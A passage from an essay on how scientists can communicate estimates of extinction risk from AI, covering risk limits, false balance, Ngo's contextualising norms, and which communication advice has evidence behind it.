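A speaker can be sure of her limit for acceptable risk and still be unsure whether a risk exceeds it. Suppose her limit is 1 in 1,000, and she thinks the chance of extinction is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, depending on whether a certain safety method works. If she considers the two equally likely, her overall probability is about 1 in 200, which is five times her limit. If she gives the higher figure only a 5 per cent chance of being right, her overall probability is about 1 in 2,000, and the risk is acceptable by her own standard. She should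 therefore let evidence about the safety method change her verdict, even if she remains just as sure of her limit.

Another objection is that if she admits her verdict is a judgement, broadcasters will treat every opposing view as equally good. Doing so with well-established facts would be false balance. Knutti and colleagues call it extremely likely that human activity caused most of the warming since about 1950. A programme that gave equal time to someone who denied this would mislead its audience, but a debate between supporters of a 1.5°C limit and a 2°C limit would not. Separating the estimate from the limit helps an editor tell these debates apart. With AI, though, researchers also disagree widely about the estimate, so reporting a range of views on it is usually accurate.

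An opponent may still use the admission to dismiss the whole warning as opinion. The speaker can answer that the engineers' figure for the dam did not become an opinion when the residents chose a limit. This won't always calm the argument. Knutti and colleagues report that discussions of climate change often turn into ideological fights even when people state their values openly.

### Facts that listeners take as recommendations

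More seriously, listeners may not keep the parts of the statement separate. In *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses a distinction he credits to Chris Leong. Under "decoupling" norms, people consider whether a claim is true apart from what it might imply. Under "contextualising" norms, they expect the speaker to address its implications, and may think she is being evasive if she doesn't. Philosophers can say that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder without anyone supposing that they favour murder. But Ngo thinks that in policy debates, people who hear "X is worse than Y" often take the speaker to be recommending Y.

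If Ngo is right, a scientist who says only that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent may seem to be calling for a ban, and one who says it is 0.1 per cent may seem to be telling companies to go ahead. He thinks listeners have some good reasons for drawing such inferences, since people can mislead others by saying things that are literally true or by claiming that they are "just asking questions". He advises speakers to learn what listeners are likely to infer and to address it. The scientist could add, "I'm not recommending a ban, because I don't know whether it would make us safer."

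Ngo lists reasons why someone might refuse to start a war even to prevent an outcome they think is terrible: a moral rule against starting wars, a fear of encouraging others to start them, or respect for people who disagree. A speaker who calls the risk from AI unacceptable may reject sabotage or violence for similar reasons, so she should say which measures she supports. Someone who calls the risk acceptable should likewise say which safety rules he would keep, or listeners may assume he wants none.

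In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs, and some people thought he was proposing a nuclear attack. One reader of Ngo's post blamed the limits of memory rather than any norm, saying that many people who hear "X would imply Y" forget the connection and remember the speaker as claiming both X and Y. Another thought the misunderstanding was avoidable, because "run some risk" is so vague.

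These are opinions, but they are a reason to be careful with conditional forecasts. "If progress is rapid, experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent" may reach the public without the condition. Readers would be less likely to miss the condition if the writer also gave the 2 per cent forecast for slow progress.

Ngo accepts that this extra work will lead some people to decide that a statement is no longer worth making, and he doesn't consider their silence dishonest. But if careful scientists keep quiet about their estimates, the public will hear mostly from less careful people.

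### Which advice has evidence behind it

| Advice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Give a range in numbers rather than a vague warning | Experiments, mostly on official statistics |
| Don't claim more certainty than the evidence supports | Experiments on vaccines and witnesses, as well as honesty |
| Don't tell people that they have to agree | Experiments on health messages |
| Define the event and name the source | Honesty, and surveys whose answers changed with the wording |
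| Say which measures you support | Ngo's argument and a few examples |
| Name the limit and present the verdict as your own | Honesty alone |
| Say who should decide | Honesty and fairness alone |

None of the experiments tested forecasts of extinction, so even the advice at the top of the table might not apply to them. Some speakers may lose credibility by presenting the verdict as their own, as the research on disclosed values suggested. The argument for doing so anyway is that the people who would bear the risk have a claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable.
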